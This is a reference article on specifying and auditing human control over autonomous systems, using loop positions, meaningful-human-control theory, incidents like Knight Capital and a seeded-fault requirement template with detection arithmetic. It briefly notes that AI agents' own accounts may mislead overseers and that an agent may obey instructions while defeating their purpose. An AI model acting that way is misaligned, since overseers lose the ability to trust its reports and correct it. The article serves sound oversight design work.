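# Human control guarantees for autonomous systems: how to specify and audit the capacity to oversee

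## What a human control guarantee promises

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a self-driving car, a trading program that places its own orders, or an AI agent that edits files and runs commands. People who regulate, buy or build these systems usually want someone to be able to step in when one goes wrong. A human control guarantee is a claim that, under stated conditions, a person can recognise and correct the system's dangerous behaviour in time. The claim must be written so that a test could show it to be false. The overseer is the person whose job is to watch the system and intervene.

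Most statements about human involvement could not fail a test. One example is "a human reviews the output", said of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head CT scans, a case that *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through in detail. If a radiologist opens and signs every report, the statement is true, even if she signs each one within four seconds or her corrections reach the ward after the patient has gone home. The hospital could instead claim that, with this version of the tool and at no more than fifteen scans an hour, its radiologists catch at least 95 of every 100 bleeds that the tool misses, early enough to change the treatment, and wrongly overturn no more than 5 of every 100 correct reports. (The figures are invented.) This claim is worth having because an inspector could show it to be false by slipping known errors into the queue and counting the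 results.

Definitions of human oversight differ in the same way. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes the broad usage as supervision by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence what the system does. An organisation can meet that definition by appointing someone. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by whether it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. That standard is much harder to meet. It is also harder to measure, because serious harms are rare and a hospital could wait years for enough of them. Counting caught errors instead gives an answer sooner.

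### Three positions for the human

Writers on automation commonly classify people by their position relative to a "loop". A person in the loop approves each action, while a person on the loop monitors the system and can step in. In a third arrangement, people set limits before the system runs. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, instead define these roles by their causal effect on decisions. With a person in the loop, the process produces no decision without that person's contribution. With a person on the loop, the process produces a decision by default, but the person can prevent, change or override it. In the third arrangement, which Baum and Laux call the anticipatory mode, a person limits what the system may do and revises the limits after inspecting its behaviour, but cannot intervene in an individual decision as it happens.

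The difference between a gate and a switch is easy to miss. On a well-known scale of automation levels, the computer at level 5 acts only if the human approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the human vetoes within a limited time. If the operator falls asleep, the computer does nothing at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6.

One person can hold all three positions at once. Baum and Laux describe a car that changes lanes only when the driver confirms (a gate), picks its own route unless the driver overrides it (a switch), and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could react. The driver can influence the braking only by adjusting its sensitivity in advance.

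None of this establishes whether the person can change the outcome. As Lumbroso (2026) points out in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, some coding agents ask users to approve commands they can't realistically assess in the time available. Someone can operate such an approval gate without understanding anything. The request can also come too late. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), an agent that asks only after it has done something irreversible is notifying the user rather than giving them control.

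A stop switch can go unused even when people are able to press it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an incident at Davis station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. The stop button was marked and beside them, and nobody needed permission to press it, but no one did until a transit employee stopped the escalator. The man died ten days later.

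Limits set in advance cover only the situations their author anticipated. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a self-driving car whose safety plan assumes an occupant can take over in heavy rain. The plan fails when a parent uses the car to send children to school alone.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual weakness of each position. People who approve actions start to rubber-stamp them as volume rises, people who monitor become less vigilant, and people who set objectives and review aggregate results notice harm to individuals late. The paper recommends layering the positions according to what is at stake. This is sensible, but layering can still leave everyone involved unable to change anything, and approving each action is not an option for an agent that takes many actions in a long task.

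### Control and oversight

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) draws a distinction that comes closer to what a guarantee needs, between control and oversight, which regulators and companies often use interchangeably. The paper starts from research on company boards, which describes control as the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight as watching others' activities without doing things directly. In AI, control means operational measures, technical or human, that act on the system before or during its operation to prevent failures, such as programmed limits or an operator who can shut the system down. Oversight detects failures, remedies them, or gives people reasons to avoid the next one. It includes log reviews, accident investigations, appeals to a human and legal liability. Oversight can also be active, as when someone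 monitors a running system, but then it prevents harm only by triggering control, so an alarm prevents no harm if the person it reaches has no means of acting.

Limits programmed in advance and human judgement during operation can prevent different failures. Programmed limits work where engineers can define every relevant situation, and they are the only option where the machine acts too fast for people to intervene. Manheim and Homewood give the example of the pump that injects fuel into an engine. Where the range of situations is open-ended, engineers cannot define them all, so somebody has to judge as events unfold. That judgement prevents harm only if the person can understand and react before the harm occurs.

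Review after the event can undo a reversible failure, as when a bank catches a fraudulent payment and recovers the money. If the failure is irreversible, review comes too late to help the people the failure hurt and can only make a repeat less likely. Manheim and Homewood conclude that such passive methods cannot by themselves prevent people from losing control of an AI system.

Their distinction between control and oversight is less sharp than it first appears, as they concede. Suppose a human inspector at the end of an automated production line rejects bad items. The same work counts as oversight after the fact if the system includes only the machines, and as control by a human in the loop if it includes the whole factory. Anyone who offers a guarantee therefore has to name the harm in question, which here means saying whether it occurs when a bad item leaves the machine or when it leaves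 the building.

Sources also define the key terms differently. Baum and Laux reserve "human overseer" for someone prepared and positioned to intervene, whereas Manheim and Homewood allow oversight without intervention. European law is closer to the stricter sense. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads it, requires a person who is able to override the system, not just one who is present. A human control guarantee concerns control in Manheim and Homewood's sense, because it promises correction before harm occurs. Oversight is how people notice that correction is needed. An overseer's oversight capacity consists of the information, understanding, time, authority and working means of intervention that the job requires.

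### Nominal oversight and "humanwashing"

Oversight is nominal when it exists on paper but the overseer lacks the capacity to change outcomes. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), relying on 2024 reports by Human Rights Watch and by a journalist, describes officers who took as little as twenty seconds to approve a military targeting system's outputs, mainly confirming one demographic characteristic, without examining or understanding how the system had classified the person. A record of those decisions would still show a human approval each time. The account is second-hand, and the twenty-second figure is for the fastest approvals, not the typical ones.

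A quick approval can still be meaningful. Lumbroso notes that a one-word approval can follow real deliberation, if the reasons are on record and the approver has read them. An approval is empty when nobody could have retrieved the reasons for it. Even a diligent overseer may lack control. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control that arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so.

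Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) go further in *Humanwashing*, arguing that the phrase "human in the loop" now mostly serves to make products look safe, much as "greenwashing" makes them look environmentally friendly. Part of their case concerns the metaphor. In early remote-controlled robots the loop was literal, because sensors sent information to a person whose instructions went back to the machine. A system that scores loan applicants or triages patients has no such return path. Being "in the loop" there can mean only that someone sees the information, as when a colleague copies you into an email, but the phrase suggests that this person controls the system.

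The other part is incentives. Some European data-protection rights apply only to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company can benefit from mentioning a human without specifying what that person does. Wilson and colleagues also cite Ben Green, who argued in a 2022 article on government algorithms that oversight policies let public agencies adopt flawed systems and avoid accountability for the results.

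Their main empirical support is a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which humans and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. The loss appeared where the AI alone outperformed the human alone. This is evidence against the assumption that adding a person always helps. But the survey measures the overall quality of joint decisions, and a guarantee is about something narrower. A reviewer who spoils some good outputs but catches the one lethal error may lower the average and still be worth having. Whether real reviewers catch that error needs to be measured directly.

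Wilson and colleagues suggest asking of any such claim what effect the human has and what work shows it. If no effect is evident, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing. That may judge motives too quickly, since plenty of organisations have never checked whether the human has an effect, but it seems right to put the burden of proof on whoever makes the claim. Manheim and Homewood reach a similar conclusion from an engineering perspective. They hold that a developer must argue, risk by risk, that its methods suffice, and that without this argument and outside review, an honest claim can't be distinguished from "safety-washing".

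### Why interpretation is central

Interpretive capacity is the part of oversight capacity that lets a person read the system's outputs and state accurately and early enough to decide whether to intervene. Without it, a stop button is useless because the person cannot tell when to press it.

On 1 August 2012, technicians at the US broker Knight Capital had access to a faulty trading system but did not correctly understand the fault in time for that access to help. A botched software deployment had left the company's order router faulty. Before the markets opened, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 automated emails that referred to the router and identified an error, but nobody acted on them. The company had not designed the emails as alerts, and SiliconANGLE (2013) reported that staff did not treat them as important. Once trading began, technicians worked on the live system and removed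 new code from seven servers while millions of orders kept going out. Knight traded more than 397 million shares and lost more than $460 million, according to the US securities regulator, the SEC.

A simple measure that Manheim and Homewood propose makes the dependence plain:

$$\text{share of faults corrected} = \text{coverage} \times \text{detection} \times \text{remediation}$$

Here coverage can mean the share of faults that reach an overseer, detection the share of those that the overseer recognises, and remediation the share of recognised faults that the overseer corrects in time. If every fault reaches the overseer and the stop button is flawless, coverage and remediation both equal 1. But if the overseer recognises only one fault in ten, nine in ten still get through.

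The formula is symmetrical, so a broken button also brings the product to zero. Detection deserves the most attention because an engineer can test the button by pressing it, but can't find out what a tired person will notice on a busy afternoon by inspecting the machine. The product also leaves out false alarms. An overseer who stops everything detects every fault, but in some settings needless stops are dangerous, so interpretation includes knowing when not to intervene. Perez observes that a needless stop can injure people on an escalator, and that an abrupt shutdown of a process plant can cause the release it was meant to prevent.

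AI agents make it harder for an overseer to read what the system is doing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) write in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an overseer would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, tool choices, changing plans and exchanges with other components, all of which arrive faster than anyone can review them. The agent's own account may also be misleading. They conclude that a human in the loop is a meaningful solution only if that person can "independently see into the loop".

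Lumbroso uses a small programming example to show why a summary is not enough. An agent reports that it resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. The report reads the same whether it is a true account or a gloss that discourages questions. If the agent adds that the older version still referred to a component the team had removed, a reader can check whether that is true.

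Perez's own data suggest that oversight also fails for reasons other than poor interpretation. Two language models coded some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm for the study, and in about 80 percent of the 1,213 that Perez retained, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, informational, economic and societal harms mostly involved a lack of legal authority, while physical harms and agentic systems mostly involved a lack of technical capacity. However, a collection of harms will tend to leave out cases in which someone noticed the problem in time. Authority or technical capacity would also have helped only if someone had known to use it.

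### Who answers

A decision owner is the named person who answers for the system, often someone other than the overseer. At a broker such as Knight, the chief executive has to certify the firm's risk controls under the SEC's market access rule, while other staff deal with the router. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) takes it as a basic condition that people or institutions hold authority and responsibility for an autonomous system. However, naming an owner does not make the system easier to stop, and Manheim and Homewood treat accountability as separate from oversight, though good oversight can support it without ensuring it.

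Anyone who means to rely on a human control guarantee needs to decide what it should require of the overseer, the system and the organisation around them, what evidence would show that they meet the requirement, and who is responsible when they do not. Responsibility depends heavily on the first two, because without a stated requirement and a way to check it, nobody can tell whether the owner failed to provide the means of control or the overseer had everything needed and missed the fault.

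## What a person needs in order to control a system

The debate about human control over autonomous systems began with weapons that, once launched, select and attack targets without further human involvement. Campaigners, scholars and many governments agreed that such weapons should stay under "meaningful human control", but they had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have since tried to supply one by asking what the whole arrangement of people and machines must be like, while Sterz and colleagues focus on what the overseer must be like. The two accounts overlap a good deal, but they differ on systems that run with nobody able to step in.

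### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, you are responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to strong reasons for acting otherwise and is your own. A person under a powerful drug isn't responsible, because reasons no longer affect what they do. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but isn't responsible because the process behind their actions isn't their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory from a single mind to people and machines acting together, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

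Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. The machine need not understand those reasons, but its behaviour must vary with them, much as the mercury in a thermometer varies with the temperature. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and concerns what would have happened if the facts had been different. Suppose a targeting system correctly reports that there are no children at a target. It tracks the presence of children only if it would have reported them had they been there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that reliably told wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background, and so would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

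Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands, or is in a position to understand, both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and the fact that other people may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The system is then outside meaningful human control, even though everyone means well. Tracing's main purpose is to ensure that somebody involved is able and motivated to prevent the harm, though it also affects who may fairly be blamed afterwards.

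Neither condition guarantees good behaviour. If a commander carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the weapon as under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants and the commander understands it. An inspector testing tracking therefore has to decide first whose reasons count. For self-driving cars, they suggest the traffic rules and some unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not an individual driver's interpretation of them.

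### Four conditions on the overseer

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. To do this reliably, a person needs causal power (some available action would avert the harm), epistemic access (they know that the harm is coming and which action would avert it), self-control (they are able to carry out that action) and fitting intentions (they want to carry it out). Sterz and colleagues count an overseer as effective if and only if all four conditions hold.

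To have causal power, an overseer must be able to actually affect the system or its consequences. A broken stop button gives the overseer only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores the overseer's objections by default. Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. The interpretive capacity at the core of a human control guarantee is a large part of epistemic access. The requirement of fitting intentions rules out an overseer who isn't motivated to do the job, or one who uses the position to do harm, such as a racist who overrides a university admissions system whenever it ranks applicants of colour highly.

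Self-control is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow through on it. People can lose it through exhaustion, drugs or boredom. Sterz and colleagues consider oversight of a fleet of autonomous vehicles ineffective if the work is so uneventful that a normal person can't stay attentive, even if every screen and button works. This is useful because inattention then counts as a defect in the job rather than a failing of the employee.

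The first three conditions together make up their definition of moral responsibility, so they describe an effective overseer as someone who is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment consistent with this view. Participants who had no meaningful choice while overseeing a drone felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than participants who had one. The result concerns how people felt rather than what they knew, but it suggests that removing someone's options may also change how well they think they understand the situation.

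A single feature of the job can affect several conditions. An overseer who has only a few seconds to respond to a warning may not understand it, and if the override is available for only a split second, they may not press it in time. Making overseers justify their decisions may keep them attentive, but if they have to file a report every time they override the system, they may let through an output they believe is wrong because they have no good explanation for rejecting it. Sterz and colleagues derive these effects mostly from earlier research and plausible reasoning, and say some of the links need considerable empirical work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on co-design workshops, adds that designers can't prevent bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work satisfying.

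### A button without understanding, and the reverse

A worker whose whole job is to press a stop button when a warning light comes on can stop the machine but has no idea what it is doing. (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention a similar button-pusher.) Sterz and colleagues' account implies that this worker has causal power, but that the worker's epistemic access depends on the light. Their account requires only enough knowledge to achieve the purpose of the oversight, so the worker may know enough if the light comes on for every dangerous fault. If the machine can fail in ways that the light does not detect, the worker won't know to stop it. An inspector should therefore introduce a fault that leaves the light off, because they would learn little by triggering it.

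Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would allow someone other than the worker to satisfy tracing. The engineer who designed the light may understand the machine's limits and accept responsibility for them, which would be enough. If the light also responds to the right features of the world, then the machine, light and worker together satisfy tracking. The system could then be under meaningful human control even if the worker with the button doesn't understand it.

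A pilot may understand a system but be unable to stop it. Modern airliners have collision avoidance systems that can swerve the plane away from another aircraft, and the pilot can override them. If the system turns towards the other plane and the pilot sees the mistake but the override does not work, then for Sterz and colleagues the pilot is not an effective overseer, however skilled. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven instead ask whether the pilot checked beforehand, or had others check, that the equipment would let the pilot do what they ought to do. If the pilot neglected this check, responsibility traces back to that neglect. If the pilot had no way of knowing that the override was faulty, responsibility may trace to designers or maintenance staff.

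So tracing can succeed even when nobody on board could have prevented the crash. The system still fails on tracking, because it did not respond to the reasons for avoiding the other plane. If it had turned the right way, the dead override would not have affected tracking on that occasion, but the pilot would still have lacked causal power. Anyone promising that a person can correct the system needs to find out that the override is dead before a pilot has to use it.

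### What monitoring and intervention require

Gaube and colleagues bring the four conditions closer to a working procedure. They define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law require it. The word "deliberate" excludes people who merely happen to be nearby. An organisation has to assign someone the role and train them for it.

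In this framework, overseers can monitor a system successfully only if the relevant information is available to them in time, they notice it, and they interpret it correctly. The failure at Knight Capital shows why it helps to separate these conditions. Before the markets opened, 97 emails gave staff relevant information, but staff did not pick them out as warnings. Once trading began, everyone could see that something was wrong, but the technicians misinterpreted what they saw. Better logging would not have helped with either problem. An alarm might have solved the first, but solving the second would have required technicians who understood how the router could fail, or tools that showed them how.

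To intervene, an overseer must be able to act, which requires authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with any other overseers. The intervention must also be feasible, meaning that it is available at that moment, addresses the risk and does not take too much effort or cost too much. An organisation can easily have the authority to intervene when no intervention is feasible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way of running essential services afterwards.

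Which of these matters most depends on what the oversight is for. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims. In a handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection means identifying inadequate behaviour and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means correcting errors while leaving good outputs alone, so that the human and machine together do better than either would alone. An inspector could test a handover with a drill, and error detection by placing known errors, called seeded faults, in the overseer's work. To test synergy, the inspector would need to compare the human alone, the machine alone and both together. An overseer can pass one test and fail another, so a guarantee should say which aim it covers.

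A stop button is often a poor intervention even when it works. In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) observes that people avoid emergency stops when stopping is costly and restarting is slow. Herrmann argues that systems should also let people change an automated process temporarily, without shutting it down or permanently reconfiguring it. For example, a truck's brake assistant can brake when the driver doesn't want it to because a car has pulled in close ahead from a motorway entrance. Some drivers therefore switch the assistant off and occasionally forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time and alert the driver when it resumed.

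Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels according to the mental effort they take:

1. Pausing the process, or rejecting a decision until circumstances change.
2. Taking over manually, or correcting a single decision.
3. Changing data, thresholds or rules for the current situation.
4. Making such a change as an experiment, to see what it does.
5. Changing how the system will handle a future period or certain types of future case.
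6. Changing several connected processes while keeping track of the side effects.

"The overseer can intervene" can mean anything from pressing pause to predicting how several automated systems will affect one another. A person who can intervene at level 1 in two seconds may need an hour at level 5. However, Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan actions, not from watching overseers. Herrmann also reports that no empirical studies had yet established what an intervention interface requires.

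Herrmann's proposal allows a system to end an intervention by itself if the intervention might lead to danger, which is hard to reconcile with a human control guarantee. Ending the intervention could be sensible in a car whose driver has taken over and then fallen asleep. But if the machine's assessment of danger is wrong, it will take control back from the person who was correcting it. Temporary interventions are worth having alongside a stop the machine can't cancel, but they shouldn't replace it.

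So far the overseer has been one person near the machine. Gaube and colleagues add people who watch for problems across many cases and retrain or redesign the system, and others who enforce legal and contractual duties. (They also provide a template for documenting who does what.) Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, gives these more distant people a larger role. Calvert reviewed work on weapons, automated driving and healthcare, along with five related concepts, and derived nine principles. Tracking and tracing are two of them. The other seven are to:

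- distinguish "proximal" control by those close to the operation from "distal" control by designers, regulators and society;
- treat the technology, its users and the institutions around them as one system;
- apply the conditions both when designing a system and when evaluating it;
- keep updating the system and the people in it;
- involve a broad range of stakeholders;
- make clear how human and machine share control;
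- build in redundancy, so that one failure does not remove control altogether.

Redundancy is new to the theory, according to Calvert. It would have helped the pilot whose override did not work. Calvert uses "updating" to cover both drivers who learn from experience and machines that learn from past events, and sees both as ways to improve control. But a machine that changes as it learns may differ from the version someone tested, and its overseer may be relying on an outdated understanding of it. A guarantee for such a system needs an expiry date, or at least a rule about which changes require a new test.

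### Must someone be able to act at the time?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think a system can be under human control even if it acts too fast for anyone to intervene. They discuss Roorda's argument that commanders can keep sufficient control over an autonomous weapon with no human involved in the attack itself, provided they followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before deploying it. The procedure should confine the weapon to circumstances where it will behave as the commanders intend, and a commander who uses it elsewhere is clearly at fault. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that control does not require closeness in space or time. But they doubt that current procedures suffice, because a commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can comply with the law on the particular battlefield and whether an enemy could tamper with its software,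 and a rule requiring commanders to know these things does not ensure that they do.

A person at the controls may add nothing. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes a weapon whose operator has very little time to veto an attack, and asks whether a human really controls it. If the operator has no time to assess the target, the veto protects nobody, and the effort would be better spent on limiting what the weapon can do and where it may go. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same reasoning to a car that can't interact safely with pedestrians and cyclists. Planners can keep the car under control by giving it a separate lane where it never meets them. *Meaningful human command* (2023) suggests the word "command" for such arrangements. It proposes that people issue directives to a weapon in advance, and asks whether the weapon might then remain under human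 command even if it acts too fast for human control.

Others insist on a person who acts at the time. O'Connell and Asaro, whom Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite as opponents of Roorda's view, require a human operator to take a "near-time decision" to start each individual attack. Roff and Moyes, in a passage that Calvert quotes, require "timely human action and a potential for timely intervention". Starting each attack is a gate, while intervening in one can be a switch. Both demands arise because tracking depends on foresight. Someone has to work out in advance which features of the world matter and check that the machine responds to them. The wolf classifier would have passed any test designed without snow in mind. A person who is present can notice a reason to stop that nobody wrote down.

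Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept much of this for the weapons of their time. They agree that an autonomous weapon that started attacks unsupervised on an unstructured battlefield would not be under meaningful human control, partly because it could not tell ordinary civilians from those who appear to be taking part in armed resistance. They disagree with the critics about whether a better system, used only for suitable operations, would still need human supervision.

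*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) raises a further difficulty for tracking, which is that a system can respond perfectly to the reasons that bear on its immediate action but not to longer-term ones. For instance, an AI agent might carry out each of its user's instructions exactly while defeating their purpose. The paper also discusses the objection that if moral reasons are reasons for everyone, a system that responds to them is not responding to any particular person's reasons, so tracking alone cannot identify who is responsible. This is a problem only for theories that rely solely on tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require tracing, which does identify a person.

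The two positions require different inspections. To test tracking, the inspector varies the situation, for example by presenting a husky on snow, a wolf on grass, or a target with and without children, and watches how the machine responds. The inspector then questions the designers and commanders to find out whether any of them understands the machine's limits and accepts responsibility for it. Neither step requires an overseer to be present. To test whether someone can act at the time, the inspector makes the machine go wrong and records whether the overseer notices, whether they understand the problem, and whether they stop the machine before it does harm.

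The tracking test and the overseer test give different answers mainly when the designers do not rely on an operator. A car that has no driver controls and runs in a separate lane could pass the tracking test, but it would fail the overseer test because it has no overseer. A car that mistakes a white truck for the sky, as happened in a fatal crash in 2016, fails the tracking test if the inspector examines only the car. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count human operators as part of the system, so the system could pass if a driver reliably corrected such mistakes. The inspector would then have to test the driver for the tracking test too.

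A promise that a person can correct dangerous behaviour in time therefore needs the overseer test. If nobody can act in time, a manufacturer can still show that its machine responds properly to a wide range of situations and that its engineers understand the limits of that range. This may well protect people better than a token operator would, but the manufacturer should present it as a claim about the machine and its designers.

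### How much is enough

None of these accounts specifies how much control is enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that in practice someone may need to set a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond, and that it will vary with the setting. A care robot, for example, should be more responsive to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. Sterz and colleagues offer an "if and only if" definition, but their definitions of causal power and epistemic access use the word "sufficient". They defend this vagueness as essential, because different settings need different amounts of knowledge and power, and they leave others to decide how much is enough. Calvert describes an earlier method that scores how well the people involved with an automated vehicle satisfy tracing, but someone still has to decide which score is good enough.

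Conceptual analysis can therefore show without any experiment that a guarantee is false, for instance when the override doesn't work or the overseer never receives the relevant information, but it can't show that a guarantee is true. A radiologist who reads fifteen scans an hour has four minutes for each. All of these accounts imply that she needs time to understand what she is looking at, but whether four minutes is enough depends on how many of the tool's mistakes radiologists catch in that time and how many missed bleeds the hospital will accept.

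## Writing the guarantee as a requirement that can fail

Software teams write requirements that state what a system must do in terms a tester can check. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (2025) describes requirements for human oversight as still underdeveloped. They are hard to write partly because they have to cover a person's performance as well as a program's, so somebody must decide beforehand how many faults the person may miss.

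The template below is this reference's own illustration, built from published parts, and nobody has tried it in practice. In the example, which is also invented, a benefits office runs an AI agent that reviews existing claims and proposes 600 payment suspensions a day. Each suspension takes effect after four hours unless a caseworker stops it. On a typical day, 30 of the 600 are wrong because the agent has attributed someone else's wages to the claimant.

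### The clauses

| Clause | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| System version | Release 4.2 of the agent, with its prompts, data sources, permissions and the caseworkers' screen |
| Operating conditions | Claims already in payment; at most 5 proposals an hour for each caseworker on duty; at most 6% of proposals wrong |
| Overseer's qualifications | Caseworkers who have decided such claims without the agent in the past three months and passed an unaided test on seeded faults |
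| Maximum workload | 30 cases a day for each caseworker, at 12 minutes a case |
| Class of fault | Suspensions that rest on someone else's wages |
| Minimum hit rate | Caseworkers stop at least 95% of these suspensions |
| Maximum false-alarm rate | Caseworkers stop no more than 5% of sound suspensions |
| Time budget | Four working hours from the moment the proposal appears on the screen |
| Confidence level | 95%, under a test plan that the office fixes beforehand |
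| If a condition lapses | The agent makes no new proposals, and pending suspensions need a caseworker's approval |

The version clause has to cover more than the model. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal that nobody has yet validated, ties each piece of evidence to a whole configuration, including prompts, tools, permissions, data and controls. If the evidence depends critically on the changed part, a major change invalidates it, a minor change requires a new test, and a patch only requires someone to confirm that the evidence still holds. These rules don't catch many small patches that add up to a different system, so Srivastava also advises organisations to limit cumulative change.

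The operating conditions include the agent's error rate because the hit rate measures only the share of wrong suspensions that caseworkers stop. If they stop 95% of 30 wrong suspensions a day, an average of 1.5 people a day still lose money they are entitled to, or about 375 in a year of 250 working days. If bad wage data doubled the agent's errors, that number would double and the office would still meet its hit rate.

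A training certificate is weak evidence that a caseworker can still spot a bad match. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) requires reviewers who can do the task unaided, and proposes measuring this by how many seeded faults they catch without help. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite the rules for US reactor operators, who keep active status only if they work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume. Gan and Gan suggest a similar minimum for people who check automated work, set by the hit rate they need to achieve instead of by hours.

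The fault clause is deliberately narrow. Seeding certain kinds of fault measures only how well people detect those kinds, as Gan and Gan warn. A caseworker who always spots a stranger's wages may never notice that the agent has misread a tenancy agreement. To promise anything about tenancy agreements, the office needs another fault clause and another set of seeded faults.

### From a cue on the screen to a stopped suspension

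A caseworker stops a wrong suspension only if several things go right in a row. The screen has to show a cue, such as an employer in a city where the claimant has never lived. The caseworker has to notice it, interpret it correctly (as a bad match, not as evidence of a secret job) and cancel the suspension before the four hours are up. These links follow the conditions for monitoring and intervention that Gaube and colleagues set out. Suppose the screen shows a cue for 95% of wrong suspensions, and that caseworkers notice 90% of those cues, correctly interpret 85% of the ones they notice, and then cancel 98% in time:

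$$0.95 \times 0.90 \times 0.85 \times 0.98 \approx 0.71$$

If caseworkers check all 600 cases, they stop about 21 of the 30 wrong suspensions. About nine people a day still lose their payments by mistake, even though none of the four figures looks alarming. The office fails its own 95% requirement, and repairing the weakest link wouldn't be enough, because even perfect interpretation would raise the product to only 0.84. To reach 0.95, the four links would have to average nearly 0.99.

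The multiplication works only if the office measures each link on the cases that got through the previous one. The 0.85 has to come from cues that caseworkers noticed for themselves at work. If an instructor pointed out every cue in a classroom, the figure would also cover subtle cues that caseworkers normally overlook, and those may be harder to interpret. The chain is good for finding where faults slip through. To test the guarantee itself, the office should seed faults into the real queue and count how many of them caseworkers stop.

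Having a second caseworker check every case may not improve the hit rate. If the two made their mistakes independently, both would miss only about 8% of the faults (0.29 × 0.29), and the hit rate would rise to 92%. But they look at the same screen, so neither sees any sign of a fault when the cue is missing, and if the same confusing records mislead both, the second check adds nothing. Srivastava advises against assuming that two safeguards fail independently unless a test has shown it. Until then, the chance that both fail could be as high as the smaller of their two failure rates, here 29%, which would leave the hit rate at 71%.

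### Telling faults apart, and being ready to act

Some caseworkers reach a 71% hit rate because they are good at telling wrong suspensions from sound ones, but others may reach it by stopping a great many suspensions of both kinds. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to overseers. Sensitivity is how well a person can detect errors, and response bias is their tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. Clearer wage records might raise a caseworker's sensitivity, while a manager who tells the team "if in doubt, stop it" changes their response bias.

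Both can be calculated from the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F) \qquad\qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

Here $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. A higher $d'$ (pronounced "d-prime") means greater sensitivity, and a higher $c$ means the person needs more evidence before intervening. With a hit rate of 71% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the caseworkers have a $d'$ of about 2.2 and a $c$ of about 0.5, so they lean towards letting suspensions through.

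Even with a 5% false-alarm rate, the caseworkers block about 28 sound suspensions a day, because 570 of the 600 are sound. That is more than the 21 wrong ones they stop. Each sound suspension they block means that the office keeps paying someone who isn't entitled to the money and somebody has to look at the case again.

Suppose the manager insists that caseworkers stop enough doubtful suspensions to catch 95% of the wrong ones. If their sensitivity stays the same, their false-alarm rate rises to about 29%, and they block some 164 sound suspensions a day. This estimate is optimistic, because being more suspicious doesn't help when a caseworker cancels too late. Gan and Gan use the formula in reverse, choosing the two rates first and then calculating the sensitivity reviewers need. For 95% hits and 5% false alarms, $d'$ must be about 3.3. To reach that sensitivity, caseworkers need better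 information, more skill or more time, because telling them to be careful isn't enough.

The template therefore limits both rates, and overall accuracy cannot replace them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models acting as overseers, notes that a judge's accuracy can change because the judge has become better at telling good work from bad or because it has become more suspicious, and that these two changes call for opposite remedies.

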